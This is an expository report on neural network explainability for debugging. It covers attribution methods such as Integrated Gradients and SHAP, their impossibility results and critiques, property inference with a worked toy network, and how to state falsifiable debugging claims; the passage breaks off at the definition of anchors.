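# From attribution to property inference: turning explanations of neural networks into checkable statements for debugging

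## Attributions, properties and faults

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure sets so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. Because no programmer writes the rules that lead from input to output, a fault can't be traced to a line of code, so people who debug networks work from statements about them. One kind of statement is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a sensor reading) a score meant to show how much it contributed to one output. Another is a property, a statement that every input satisfying one condition gets an output satisfying another. Attributions are easy to compute but hard to contradict. Finding a property takes more work, but a single input can refute it, and a program can sometimes prove it if the network is small.

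Attributions can expose bugs. *Using Attribution to Understand Deep Neural Networks* (Sundararajan, 2021), a talk abstract, describes a network that predicted cancer from X-rays with good accuracy on images kept out of training. When Sundararajan and colleagues attributed its predictions to the pixels, they found that it relied on barely visible pen marks that doctors had made on the images rather than on the pathology, and the model never went into use.

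O'Reilly's *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from a handbook on explainable AI by practitioners at Google Cloud, opens with a fuller account of what appears to be the same case. In this version, the model did very well in testing but terribly in hospitals, and its developers spent months looking for the reason. An attribution method then highlighted a scatter of pixels in the lower left of an X-ray. These puzzled everyone until a close look revealed faint scratches, which turned out to be a radiologist's pen marks around the diseased area. Images in the hospital lacked these marks because they went to the model before any radiologist had drawn on them. The developers built a new dataset without marks, and the new model did about as well in training and better in practice. The two accounts differ on whether the model ever reached a hospital, and neither gives an accuracy figure. The story illustrates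 how an attribution can help, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

The scores highlighted the pixels, but a person had to recognise them as ink, know that ink is not a disease, and know that images in the clinic have none. In another case from the same chapter, eye doctors in the UK trained a model on retinal scans and found that it could predict a patient's sex, which no ophthalmologist had known was visible in the eye. An attribution method highlighted the optic nerve and the blood vessels, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model had found something real. They may have been right, but the scores alone do not distinguish this case from the one with the ink. People found the anatomy reassuring and the ink alarming because of what they already knew about eyes and X-rays.

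### Attribution and baseline

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the standard definition of an attribution. Let $F$ be the function the network computes, which takes $n$ numbers and returns one score, such as the score for "cancer". An attribution of $F$ at an input $x$, relative to a baseline $x'$, is a list of $n$ numbers in which the $i$-th is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to $F(x)$.

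The baseline is a reference input that stands for absence. Attributing a diagnosis to pen marks means comparing it with what the network would have output without them, and the baseline provides that comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-black picture for images and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text. Some choice of this kind is unavoidable. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the main families of methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of them depend on such assumptions, which users rarely see.

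The most obvious score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. It fails on very simple functions, such as $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the usual building block of such networks. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets a score of zero, even though it is the only input and moving it from the baseline $x' = 0$ to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

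Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids this by collecting gradients along the whole way from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels. In the example above, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1. For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 points on the line are usually enough to come within 5 per cent of its value.

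The scores satisfy *completeness*, meaning that they add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and provides a numerical check. If the computed scores don't add up to this difference, the sum that approximates the integral needs more points. Completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided, since a curved path from baseline to input would give the same total but could give different shares. The scores also satisfy *linearity*. If a function is a weighted sum of two others, $aF_1 + bF_2$, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

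*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, a method that reveals an input's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the model's expected output, given the features already revealed. A feature's score is its average change over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

### A network small enough to work by hand

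Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, use a toy network that is convenient for seeing what these definitions amount to. It takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, passes them through two hidden layers of two neurons each, and produces a score for each of two classes:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,h_1 - 0.2\,h_2), \qquad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-0.5\,h_1 + 0.1\,h_2)$$

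$$y_1 = g_1 - g_2, \qquad y_2 = g_2 - g_1$$

The network predicts class 1 when $y_1$ is larger than $y_2$. For the input $(2, -3)$, the first layer computes $2 - (-3) = 5$ and $2 + (-3) = -1$, and ReLU gives $h_1 = 5$ and $h_2 = 0$. The second layer computes 2.5 and $-2.5$, and ReLU gives $g_1 = 2.5$ and $g_2 = 0$. The outputs are $y_1 = 2.5$ and $y_2 = -2.5$, so the network predicts class 1.

Integrated Gradients can attribute $y_1$ to the two inputs, with $(0, 0)$ as the baseline, where every neuron and both outputs are zero. The straight line from the baseline to the input consists of the points $(2\alpha, -3\alpha)$. Past the baseline, $x_1 - x_2 = 5\alpha$ is positive and $x_1 + x_2 = -\alpha$ is negative, so $h_2$ and $g_2$ stay at zero and the network reduces to $y_1 = 0.5\,(x_1 - x_2)$. The gradient is constant along the line, 0.5 for $x_1$ and $-0.5$ for $x_2$, so no averaging is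 needed. The score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$ for $x_1$ and $-3 \times -0.5 = 1.5$ for $x_2$. The scores sum to 2.5, as completeness requires. The class depends on the margin $y_1 - y_2$, which is twice $y_1$ because $y_2$ is always $-y_1$. By linearity, the scores for the margin are therefore 2.0 for $x_1$ and 3.0 for $x_2$.

SHAP, which averages over the orders in which features can be revealed, divides the same 2.5 differently if 0 stands in for each hidden feature. Revealing $x_1$ first raises $y_1$ from 0 to 0.6, and revealing $x_2$ then raises it to 2.5. In the other order, $y_1$ rises to 1.5 and then to 2.5. So $x_1$ adds 0.6 in one order and 1.0 in the other, an average of 0.8, and $x_2$ gets the remaining 1.7. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two ways of dividing on another function, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and acknowledge that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

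Changing the baseline also changes the scores. If we start from $(2, 0)$, where $y_1$ is already 0.6, $x_1$ does not change along the line and gets a score of 0, while $x_2$ gets all of the remaining 1.9. Each of these numbers is the right answer to a slightly different question about the same prediction, so an attribution is incomplete without its method and baseline.

### Properties

All of this concerns the single input $(2, -3)$. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog by the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, says that the method gives insight into a network's behaviour on one input only and leaves out the logic by which the network combines features. It also raises the question of whether insights into a network as a whole could become guarantees of some form. Ankur Taly, one of the three, later co-wrote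 a 2019 paper about guarantees, which is the source of the toy network.

Its central object is a statement of the form $Pre \Rightarrow Post$. Written out for a network $F$:

$$\text{for every input } X:\quad Pre(X) \Rightarrow Post(F(X))$$

A property consists of a precondition $Pre$ on the input or the hidden neurons and a postcondition $Post$ on the output, such as "class 1 has the highest score". Gopinath and colleagues also call this pair a contract, a software engineering term for a statement of what a piece of code guarantees to callers who meet its requirements.

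The property "for every input with $x_1 > 0$, the network predicts class 1" is false, although the positive score for $x_1$ at $(2, -3)$ might suggest it. At $(4, 3)$ the first layer gives $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 7$, the second gives $g_1 = 0$ and $g_2 = 0.2$, and the outputs are $y_1 = -0.2$ and $y_2 = 0.2$, so the network predicts class 2. This input is a counterexample because it satisfies the precondition, $x_1 > 0$, and violates the postcondition, that the network predicts class 1. Integrated Gradients for $y_1$ at $(4, 3)$, again from $(0, 0)$, gives $x_1$ a score of 1.6 and $x_2$ a score of $-1.8$. The score for $x_1$ is therefore larger than it was at $(2, -3)$, even though the network does not predict class 1 here.

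The formula still gives scores of 1.0 and 1.5 at $(2, -3)$, and no other input could change them. The counterexample refutes the generalisation that a reader drew from those scores, which was open to refutation only because it was stated in a form that covers other inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that explanations are a reliable guide to corrections only if evidence could in principle disprove them, and cites earlier criticism that heatmaps are often descriptive aids rather than testable claims.

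Counterexamples are easy to find by hand when a network has only two inputs, but doing so is hopeless for an image with a million pixels. A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property, and either proves that the property holds for every input that meets the precondition or returns a counterexample, though it may run out of time on large networks. Gopinath and colleagues use a verifier to prove properties whose preconditions are patterns of active and inactive neurons, including one for the toy network.

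The choice of postcondition matters for debugging. In *Prophecy*, a tool that grew out of the 2019 work, Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) distinguish a postcondition on the prediction ("the network outputs class 1") from one on correctness ("the network outputs the true label"). The first can be evaluated with the network alone, but the second also requires someone to supply the true labels, which imply some view of what the network is for.

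### Specifications and faults

The toy network has no intended task, so no one can say whether choosing class 2 at $(4, 3)$ is a mistake. Calling an output wrong requires a specification, a statement of what the model should do, regardless of what it does. The verification literature uses the word more loosely. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), for example, calls any pair of an input condition and an output condition a specification, which is what this report calls a property. The looser usage is harmless when engineers take the conditions from requirements, but it misleads when the conditions are extracted from the network itself. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman describe the rules that Prophecy extracts as likely specifications of the model, but a network cannot violate a rule that accurately describes its behaviour.

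Real specifications for neural networks are scarce. Gopinath and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that networks learn from examples, often without any high-level statement of requirements. For an ordinary program, natural requirements are that it terminates, or that it never locks up while two of its parts wait for each other. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) acknowledges that it may seem unclear what correctness means for a neural network.

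A specification can also be inadequate. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system failure as a deviation from correct service. A system can fail because it does not comply with its specification, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The X-ray model looks like the second case. If its working specification was to agree with the labels on held-out images, it complied, because those images presumably carried pen marks too.

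A fault is a defect in the model, its training data or its use that makes the model violate its specification. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, who also tested whether people can find such defects with the help of attributions, give a definition made for machine learning. A bug, for them, is any contamination, during training or in later use, that makes the model give wrong outputs or pick up "error-causing associations". They sort bugs by where the contamination sits:

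- Data contamination is a defect in the training examples, such as wrong labels, or birds that always appear against a blue sky.
- Model contamination is a defect in the parameters, as when a programming slip resets some of the weights to their initial values.
- Test-time contamination is a defect in the inputs that the finished model receives, for instance images that someone has preprocessed differently from the training images.

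The blue sky is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the real task. Pen marks on X-rays are another example.

Under the clause about error-causing associations, a model can have a bug that its test results do not show. The X-ray model already relied on pen marks during testing, when its accuracy was very high. Conversely, a classifier that gets one image wrong does not necessarily have a bug, since *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) notes that no statistical model can promise perfect accuracy. A wrong output is a symptom, and some symptoms reflect only the ordinary error rate rather than a fault. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines a bug as any imperfection that causes a discordance between existing and required conditions, so a model can have a bug only relative to a specification of what is required.

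### What a debugger has to find out

Anyone who debugs a model has to answer three questions, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

In the X-ray case, the useful explanation was a general claim that the model tends to label an image with pen marks "disease", whatever the lungs look like. A heatmap covers only one image, and Google Cloud's documentation page *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that a single attribution may not reflect the model's overall behaviour. The claim about pen marks was therefore a hypothesis, inferred from some red pixels. One could test it directly by erasing the marks from some images and drawing them on others. Neither account mentions anyone doing so, although the retrained model's better results support the hypothesis.

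Analysis of the network cannot settle whether its dependence on ink is a fault. The radiologists' knowledge settled this by supplying the requirement missing from the specification, that the verdict must not depend on ink.

Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* recommends attributions for debugging but cautions that they do not always show whether a problem comes from the model or from its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues found a problem of the first kind in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target. Several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. The architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type had to contribute identically, whatever the training data. The X-ray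 model was fixed by changing its training data, but identifying the cause still took some judgement. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this when they define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The training images had marks and the hospital's images had none, and either could be considered the defect. The developers changed the training images because the hospital could not have added the marks without making the diagnosis first.

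## What an attribution does and does not tell you about a model

A heatmap over an X-ray may lead someone to suspect that the model relies on ink. How far it supports that suspicion depends on what can be inferred about the model from the scores. By completeness, the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is a fact about only two inputs. If the model has a single feature, its score is therefore the exact effect of replacing that feature with its baseline value, but with several features, a score can differ from that effect. In the toy network at $(2, -3)$, setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers $y_1$ by 1.9, but Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ a score of 1.5 and SHAP gives it 1.7.

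People who debug models usually have other questions, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature's value changed somewhat, or whether it would change at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that if the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, no complete and linear attribution method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do better than random guessing on such questions.

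### Five models with one feature

The failure occurs even with a single feature $x$, a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Suppose model A is $\max(0, x - 1)$, and model B is $2x$ up to $x = 1$ and $3 - x$ after it. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives $x$ a score of 1 in both. But raising $x$ slightly from 2 increases A's output and decreases B's.

The flat-topped function $\min(x, 1)$ that motivated Integrated Gradients also gets a score of 1, but its gradient of zero at $x = 2$ correctly describes the effect of a small change there. Model C is $5\,(|x - 1| - 1)$, which falls from 0 to $-5$ and climbs back to 0 at $x = 2$. Its score is 0, the same as for a model that always outputs 0, but its slope at the input is 5. Replacing the factor of 5 with 5,000 would make the slope a thousand times steeper and leave the score at 0.

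| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score for $x$ | Slope just above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $\max(0, x-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: $2x$, then $3-x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: $5(\lvert x-1\rvert - 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Constant 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The problem is the distance between the baseline and the input. A baseline of 1.9 would give A a score of 0.1 and B a score of $-0.1$, with the correct signs, because over such a short interval the score is just the slope times the distance. But a baseline is supposed to represent absence, so it is usually far from the input.

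### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test. Someone has two hypotheses about a model, for example that raising $x$ slightly lowers the output ($H_0$) or raises it ($H_1$). A test is any rule that looks at the scores and picks one of the two, possibly with some randomness. Let $\mathcal{F}_0$ be the set of models for which $H_0$ is true and $\mathcal{F}_1$ the set for which $H_1$ is true. A test is then as good as its performance on the worst model in each set:

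$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} \Pr[\text{test picks } H_1], \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0} \Pr[\text{test picks } H_0]$$

A perfect test has 1 for both. Ignoring the scores and picking $H_1$ with probability $p$ gives a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that for a complete and linear method no test does better:

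$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

It needs two assumptions. First, the hypotheses must concern the model's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside that neighbourhood. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's shape near the input does not determine its values elsewhere. The class of piecewise linear functions is rich enough, and ReLU networks compute such functions.

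The proof generalises the example of A and B. With one feature, it starts from two models that have the same output at the input but different shapes near it, so that $H_0$ is true for one and $H_1$ for the other. It then changes each model outside that neighbourhood until both have the same average output over the baseline. By completeness, their scores are then equal. For many features, the proof uses models that are sums of one-feature functions. Linearity allows the method to attribute each function separately, so changing the shape for one feature doesn't affect the other features' scores. Any test therefore receives the same scores from both models and picks $H_1$ with the same probability $p$ for each, so its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1 - p$.

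Averaging over many baselines doesn't help, because a flexible model can match an average as easily as a single value. Interpreting the scores in a more sophisticated way doesn't help either, because the theorem covers every test. The proof relies on completeness, even though that property looks like a safeguard. Completeness ties the score to the model's output at the baseline, which may be unrelated to the model's behaviour near the input.

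### Recourse, spurious features and eight datasets

One application is recourse, which means telling a person which feature to change to get a different decision. Suppose the five models score loan applications, $x$ is the number of credit cards an applicant holds, and this applicant has two. A third card would raise the score from 1 to 2 under model A and lower it to 0 under model B. The applicant cannot tell from an attribution of 1 whether to get another card or cancel one.

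For a spurious feature, the two hypotheses are that the output responds to the feature near this input and that it does not. A and $\min(x, 1)$ both have a score of 1, but only A responds. C and the constant model both have a score of 0, but only C responds. So we can't tell from a high score or a zero which hypothesis is true. For example, a heatmap with nothing on the pen marks would not have shown that the X-ray model ignored them.

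Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case measures, so a single bad pair of models can make them poor. The theorem therefore doesn't show how often attributions mislead on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result, but any such result has to assume a distribution over models, and nobody knows which distribution training produces. In their experiments with neural networks trained on eight datasets, tests based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients often performed close to random guessing on recourse and spurious features. Nobody had built these networks to defeat the methods, so the failures are not limited to I-shaped or zigzag counterexamples. Results from eight datasets still can't give a failure rate for a different model and question.

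### Asking the model directly

Two evaluations are enough to separate A from B. At $x = 2.1$, A outputs 1.1 and B outputs 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general. Once someone has stated the question precisely, evaluating the model at many points around the input can answer it better than more elaborate attribution methods.

The number of queries needed for their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features that vary. Ten features take about 20,000 queries, and a million separate pixels would be infeasible. Most debugging questions are narrower. Testing whether a model relies on pen marks involves only one feature, so each X-ray needs two evaluations, one with the marks and one without. However, a model could still do something unexpected between two sampled points, and only a proof or a bound on how fast its output changes can rule that out.

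A well-chosen baseline makes an attribution resemble such a query. If the baseline is the same X-ray with only the ink erased, the scores add up to the exact effect of the ink on the output. With an all-black baseline, they add up to the effect of the lungs and the ink together. Anyone could compute the ink's effect without an attribution method by subtracting one output from the other, and the method adds the division of that effect among pixels.

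### When the scores carry information

More recent work studies which assumptions about a model would make its explanations trustworthy. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers someone who knows what class a model belongs to and its prediction at one input. An explanation is *informative* if it narrows down the predictions the model could make on a random sample of other inputs. If every pattern of predictions on the sample remains possible, the explanation adds nothing this person could rely on.

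By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its values at points that share at least one coordinate with that input. Points drawn from a continuous distribution almost never do, so a deep enough tree can make any predictions on a finite dataset and still produce the same scores. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so it cannot always do this, and SHAP becomes informative. For trees of unlimited depth, SHAP remains uninformative even with explanations for any finite number of inputs.

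Gradients are not complete, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover them, and for a small enough change a non-zero gradient gives the right direction by definition. The difficulty is that the gradient alone doesn't say how small. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general and become informative when the slope cannot change too fast. Elementary calculus shows why. If the slope of a one-feature function changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, then

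$$\big|f(x + h) - f(x) - f'(x)\,h\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta h^2$$

so the gradient has the right sign for every step shorter than $2|f'(x)|/\beta$. Without a known $\beta$, the safe step could be of any length.

A ReLU network's slope jumps at kinks, but between them the gradient is exact. In the toy network at $(2, -3)$, the gradient of $y_1$ with respect to $x_1$ is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 until $x_1$ reaches 3, where the neuron $h_2$ switches on and the slope drops to 0.3. Adding the range over which the same neurons stay on extends the gradient from a claim about one input to a claim about many.

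Two kinds of explanation passed the test even on trees of unlimited depth. One is a rule that gives every input in some region the same label. The other is the nearest input with a different label, which guarantees that every closer input shares the original label. Both are effectively properties, but the guarantee is lost if the rule allows exceptions or if a search finds an input with a different label that may not be the closest.

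*explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, takes the sceptical view that explanations are dependable only for models simple enough not to need them. It compares this to clustering, where theorems required clusters so distinct that anyone could see them. The results of Günther and colleagues are limited to tabular data and count only what an explanation excludes with certainty, so an explanation that makes some behaviour much less likely still counts as uninformative. The researchers themselves regard explanations as a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong inference does little harm.

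### Shapley scores and irrelevant features

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their collaborators have a different criticism of SHAP, which applies even when its scores are exact. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values, held fixed, guarantee the prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva showed that SHAP can give irrelevant features a non-zero score, give relevant features a score of zero, and rank irrelevant features above relevant ones.

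Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, work through an example with two features that are each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs $-0.5$ if $x_2 = 0$ and 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$. At the input $(1, 1)$ the output is 1, and $x_1 = 1$ guarantees it whatever $x_2$ is, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. SHAP works from the average output when some features are known and the rest could take any value:

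| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Revealing $x_1$ first raises the average by 0.25, from 0.75 to 1. Revealing it after $x_2$ lowers the average by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. These changes cancel, so $x_1$ gets a score of 0. Revealing $x_2$ first adds 0.5 and revealing it second adds nothing, so $x_2$ gets 0.25. Yet changing $x_2$ alone leaves the output at 1.

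In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) show how such a ranking can flip. A decision tree predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up, and it predicts 1 for every honours student. For an honours student from an urban household who studies science, honours status gets a score of 0, the household 0.08 and science $-0.5$. They then lower the predictions for non-honours arts students from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3. Honours status now ranks first, with a score of about 0.28, although the predictions for honours students have not changed. As with models A and B, the score depends on inputs far from the one it is supposed to explain.

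Such cases are common among small logical functions. Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant function of four yes-or-no variables and found irrelevant features with non-zero scores in more than 99 per cent of them. In more than 55 per cent, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. None showed the complete reversal in the two-feature example, where every relevant feature gets a score of zero and every irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones with any number of variables.

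### Replies, and an attempted repair

The early examples were open to two objections. Critics might have picked them from a handful of odd cases, or the problem might have come from treating class labels as numbers that can be averaged. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) responds to both with a family of examples that have real-valued inputs and outputs. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous one whose output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. At $(1, 1)$, SHAP still gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 0.5.

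Some defenders of SHAP appeal to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a 2025 thesis that concedes the limitations but points to discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations. They reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". Christoph Molnar, who wrote a textbook on interpretable machine learning, makes a better argument in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*. In his experience, different methods usually give consistent explanations of a model, and SHAP values can be interpreted. Their meaning is clearest in models that add up one function per feature, where a feature's SHAP value is its function's value at the given input minus that function's average. Molnar calls his examples of agreement anecdotal, and agreement would also be weak evidence if the methods missed the same things.

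Much of this dispute is about what the scores are for. SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output among the features, and in the two-feature example, learning that $x_2 = 1$ does raise the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it disagrees with logical relevance, so a SHAP score can divide that difference correctly and still count as misleading. The word therefore sounds harsher than the result. But the example does show that users shouldn't read a zero as meaning that the feature had no bearing on the prediction, as many do.

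The critics have since proposed a way to repair SHAP. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) argues that Shapley values themselves are sound and that the fault lies in the quantity SHAP divides among the features. It replaces that quantity with one that equals 1 for a set of features if fixing them guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, this gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. A tool called nuSHAP computes the new scores.

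A score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant is hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database queries that comments on SHAP in passing, notes that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Computing such a score is at least as hard, because the score would show whether the feature is relevant. For complex models, nuSHAP therefore checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs. In that sample, a rare value can look sufficient merely because few other points share it.

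Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and weights the top few features most. They report "essentially no correlation", which fits the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the average overlap was 0, but not the small iris dataset, where it was 0.84. SHAP's ranking seems to differ from the logical one mostly on larger problems, though a sampled version of the logical score is an unreliable basis for comparison there.

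*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a proof checked in Lean, that when features are strongly correlated, no feature ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete. If two features are near copies, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A ranking method must then rank the pair differently for each model, misdescribe one of the models, or leave the pair unranked. Someone debugging a single fixed model can give up stability, but the ranking may change the next time the model is trained.

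Attributions are still useful for choosing what to test. Because of the scores on the X-ray, people examined a patch of pixels that they might never have looked at otherwise, and a false lead would have wasted only a few evaluations. Missing a feature is worse, because nobody then tests it. In the two-feature example, someone who checked only the top-ranked feature would change $x_2$, see no change in the output, and never discover that $x_1$ can change the output by itself. Some tests therefore have to come from knowledge of the task. A radiologist who knew about the pen marks would have had reason to erase them from a few images even if the heatmap had shown nothing there.

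## Writing a claim that the model can refute

Erasing the pen marks from a few X-rays tests the suspicion that the model relies on ink only if someone has decided beforehand which results would count against it. Otherwise, if erasing the marks changes one diagnosis in ten, that result can be read as either reliance or noise. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that work on explaining networks suffers above all from a lack of specific hypotheses that evidence could disprove. In their view, vivid pictures make this worse by producing a feeling of understanding whether or not they are faithful to the model.

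Researchers can strengthen a weak hypothesis in steps. Suppose the hypothesis is that neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves, are the "foundation" of a network. No experiment can refute this until "foundation" is defined. Researchers could test whether such neurons exist, but finding them wouldn't show that they matter. A better hypothesis predicts that switching them off lowers test accuracy. The strongest version predicts where accuracy will fall and by how much, and compares this with the prediction of a rival hypothesis.

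### The five parts

A claim drawn from a heatmap or a list of scores needs five parts: the feature, the set of inputs, the predicted effect, the tolerance, and the result that would refute the claim. The table lists these parts for the X-ray model and the toy network. The numbers in the X-ray column are illustrative.

| Part | Pen marks on X-rays | Toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Ink drawn by a radiologist | Whether $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ |
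| Inputs | Held-out X-rays with ink that the model labels "disease" | All inputs with $x_1 > x_2$ |
| Predicted effect | Erasing the ink changes the label | The network predicts class 1 |
| Tolerance | True of at least half of these images | No exceptions |
| Refuting result | The label changes on 87 or fewer of 200 images picked at random | One such input that does not get class 1 |

Naming the feature takes judgement, since the same highlighted pixels could represent ink or the lower left corner. Without a stated set of inputs, anyone could dismiss an image that contradicts the claim as untypical. The cut-off is 87 rather than 99 because the tolerance applies to all the images in the set, while the refuting result comes from only a sample. If the true share were one half, a count of 87 or lower would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

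*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* similarly requires debugging claims to have a stable cause to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. The X-ray claim also needs a control. Erasing an equally large patch without ink should change far fewer labels. Otherwise, the label changes may come from the erasing itself rather than the loss of the ink.

### The toy network and the number of samples

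Both features have positive scores at $(2, -3)$, and the network follows the formula $0.5\,(x_1 - x_2)$ between the baseline and that input. This suggests that the network compares $x_1$ and $x_2$ and predicts class 1 whenever $x_1$ is larger. The input $(4, 3)$ refutes this claim, as it did the claim about $x_1 > 0$, because $x_1$ is larger there and the network predicts class 2.

The counterexample also helps locate the mistake. The neuron $h_2$ is zero all the way from the baseline to $(2, -3)$, but it is 7 at $(4, 3)$, where it counts against class 1. Adding the condition $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ keeps $h_2$ at zero and gives a new candidate rule. This rule doesn't cover $(4, 3)$, so that input is no evidence for it, and the rule still needs its own tests or a proof.

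Someone who hadn't thought of $(4, 3)$ could also test the original claim on inputs drawn at random from a square centred on the origin. The claim fails on one-seventh of the inputs with $x_1 > x_2$, namely those where $x_2$ is positive and $x_1$ is at most $\tfrac{7}{3}x_2$. (On some of these the two outputs tie.) The chance that 20 random inputs with $x_1 > x_2$ would all miss this region is $(6/7)^{20}$, or about 5 per cent.

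In general, if a claim fails on a share $p$ of inputs, $n$ independent draws all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, we need enough passing draws to bring this probability down to 0.05:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048, \qquad 0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$$

Drawing 59 samples without a failure supports the claim that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, and drawing 299 without a failure supports the claim that it is below 1 per cent. Someone who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs 93 draws to support the 5 per cent claim.

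These numbers do not depend on the size of the network, so the method also works for models far too large for a proof. But the bound applies only to the distribution the draws came from. Every input whose coordinates are both within 1 of $(2, -3)$ gets class 1, so even a million draws from that neighbourhood would all pass. A low failure rate also offers little protection if an adversary chooses the inputs.

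### Sufficiency, invariance and monotonicity

The toy claim has the form of a sufficient condition, with no exceptions allowed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, introduced a version that allows some. Let $x$ be the input to explain, $A$ a rule that is true of $x$, and $D(\cdot \mid A)$ a distribution over altered versions of $x$ that still satisfy the rule. The rule is an *anchor* if

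$$\Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big] \ge \tau$$

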